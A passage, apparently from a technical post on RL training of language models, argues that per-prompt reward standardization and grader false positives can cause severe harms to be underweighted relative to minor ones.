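Grading can be a bottleneck even for more common harms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader flags every harmful response but also one harmless response in 1,000. Among a million responses, it then flags about 100 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. If each flag subtracts 100,000 from the reward, centering gives an enormous penalty to about ten harmless responses for every harmful one. Standardization limits the penalty for each flagged response, whether or not it is harmful. Many graders can't distinguish a severe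 harm from a minor one in the first place.

Standardization becomes a safety problem when the policy produces harmful responses often enough to learn from them, the grader scores their severity accurately, and avoiding them conflicts with small gains elsewhere. Evidence that standardization gives severe harms too little weight under these conditions comes from the formula, worked examples and simulated driving. There is not yet direct evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

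Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation matters more as sampling improves. Once developers find enough prompts that expose rare harms, the training set may contain thousands of harmful responses that differ greatly in severity. If training still standardizes rewards within each prompt, each harm's influence depends largely on how many examples it has, so a minor harm that is easy to find can outweigh a lethal one.
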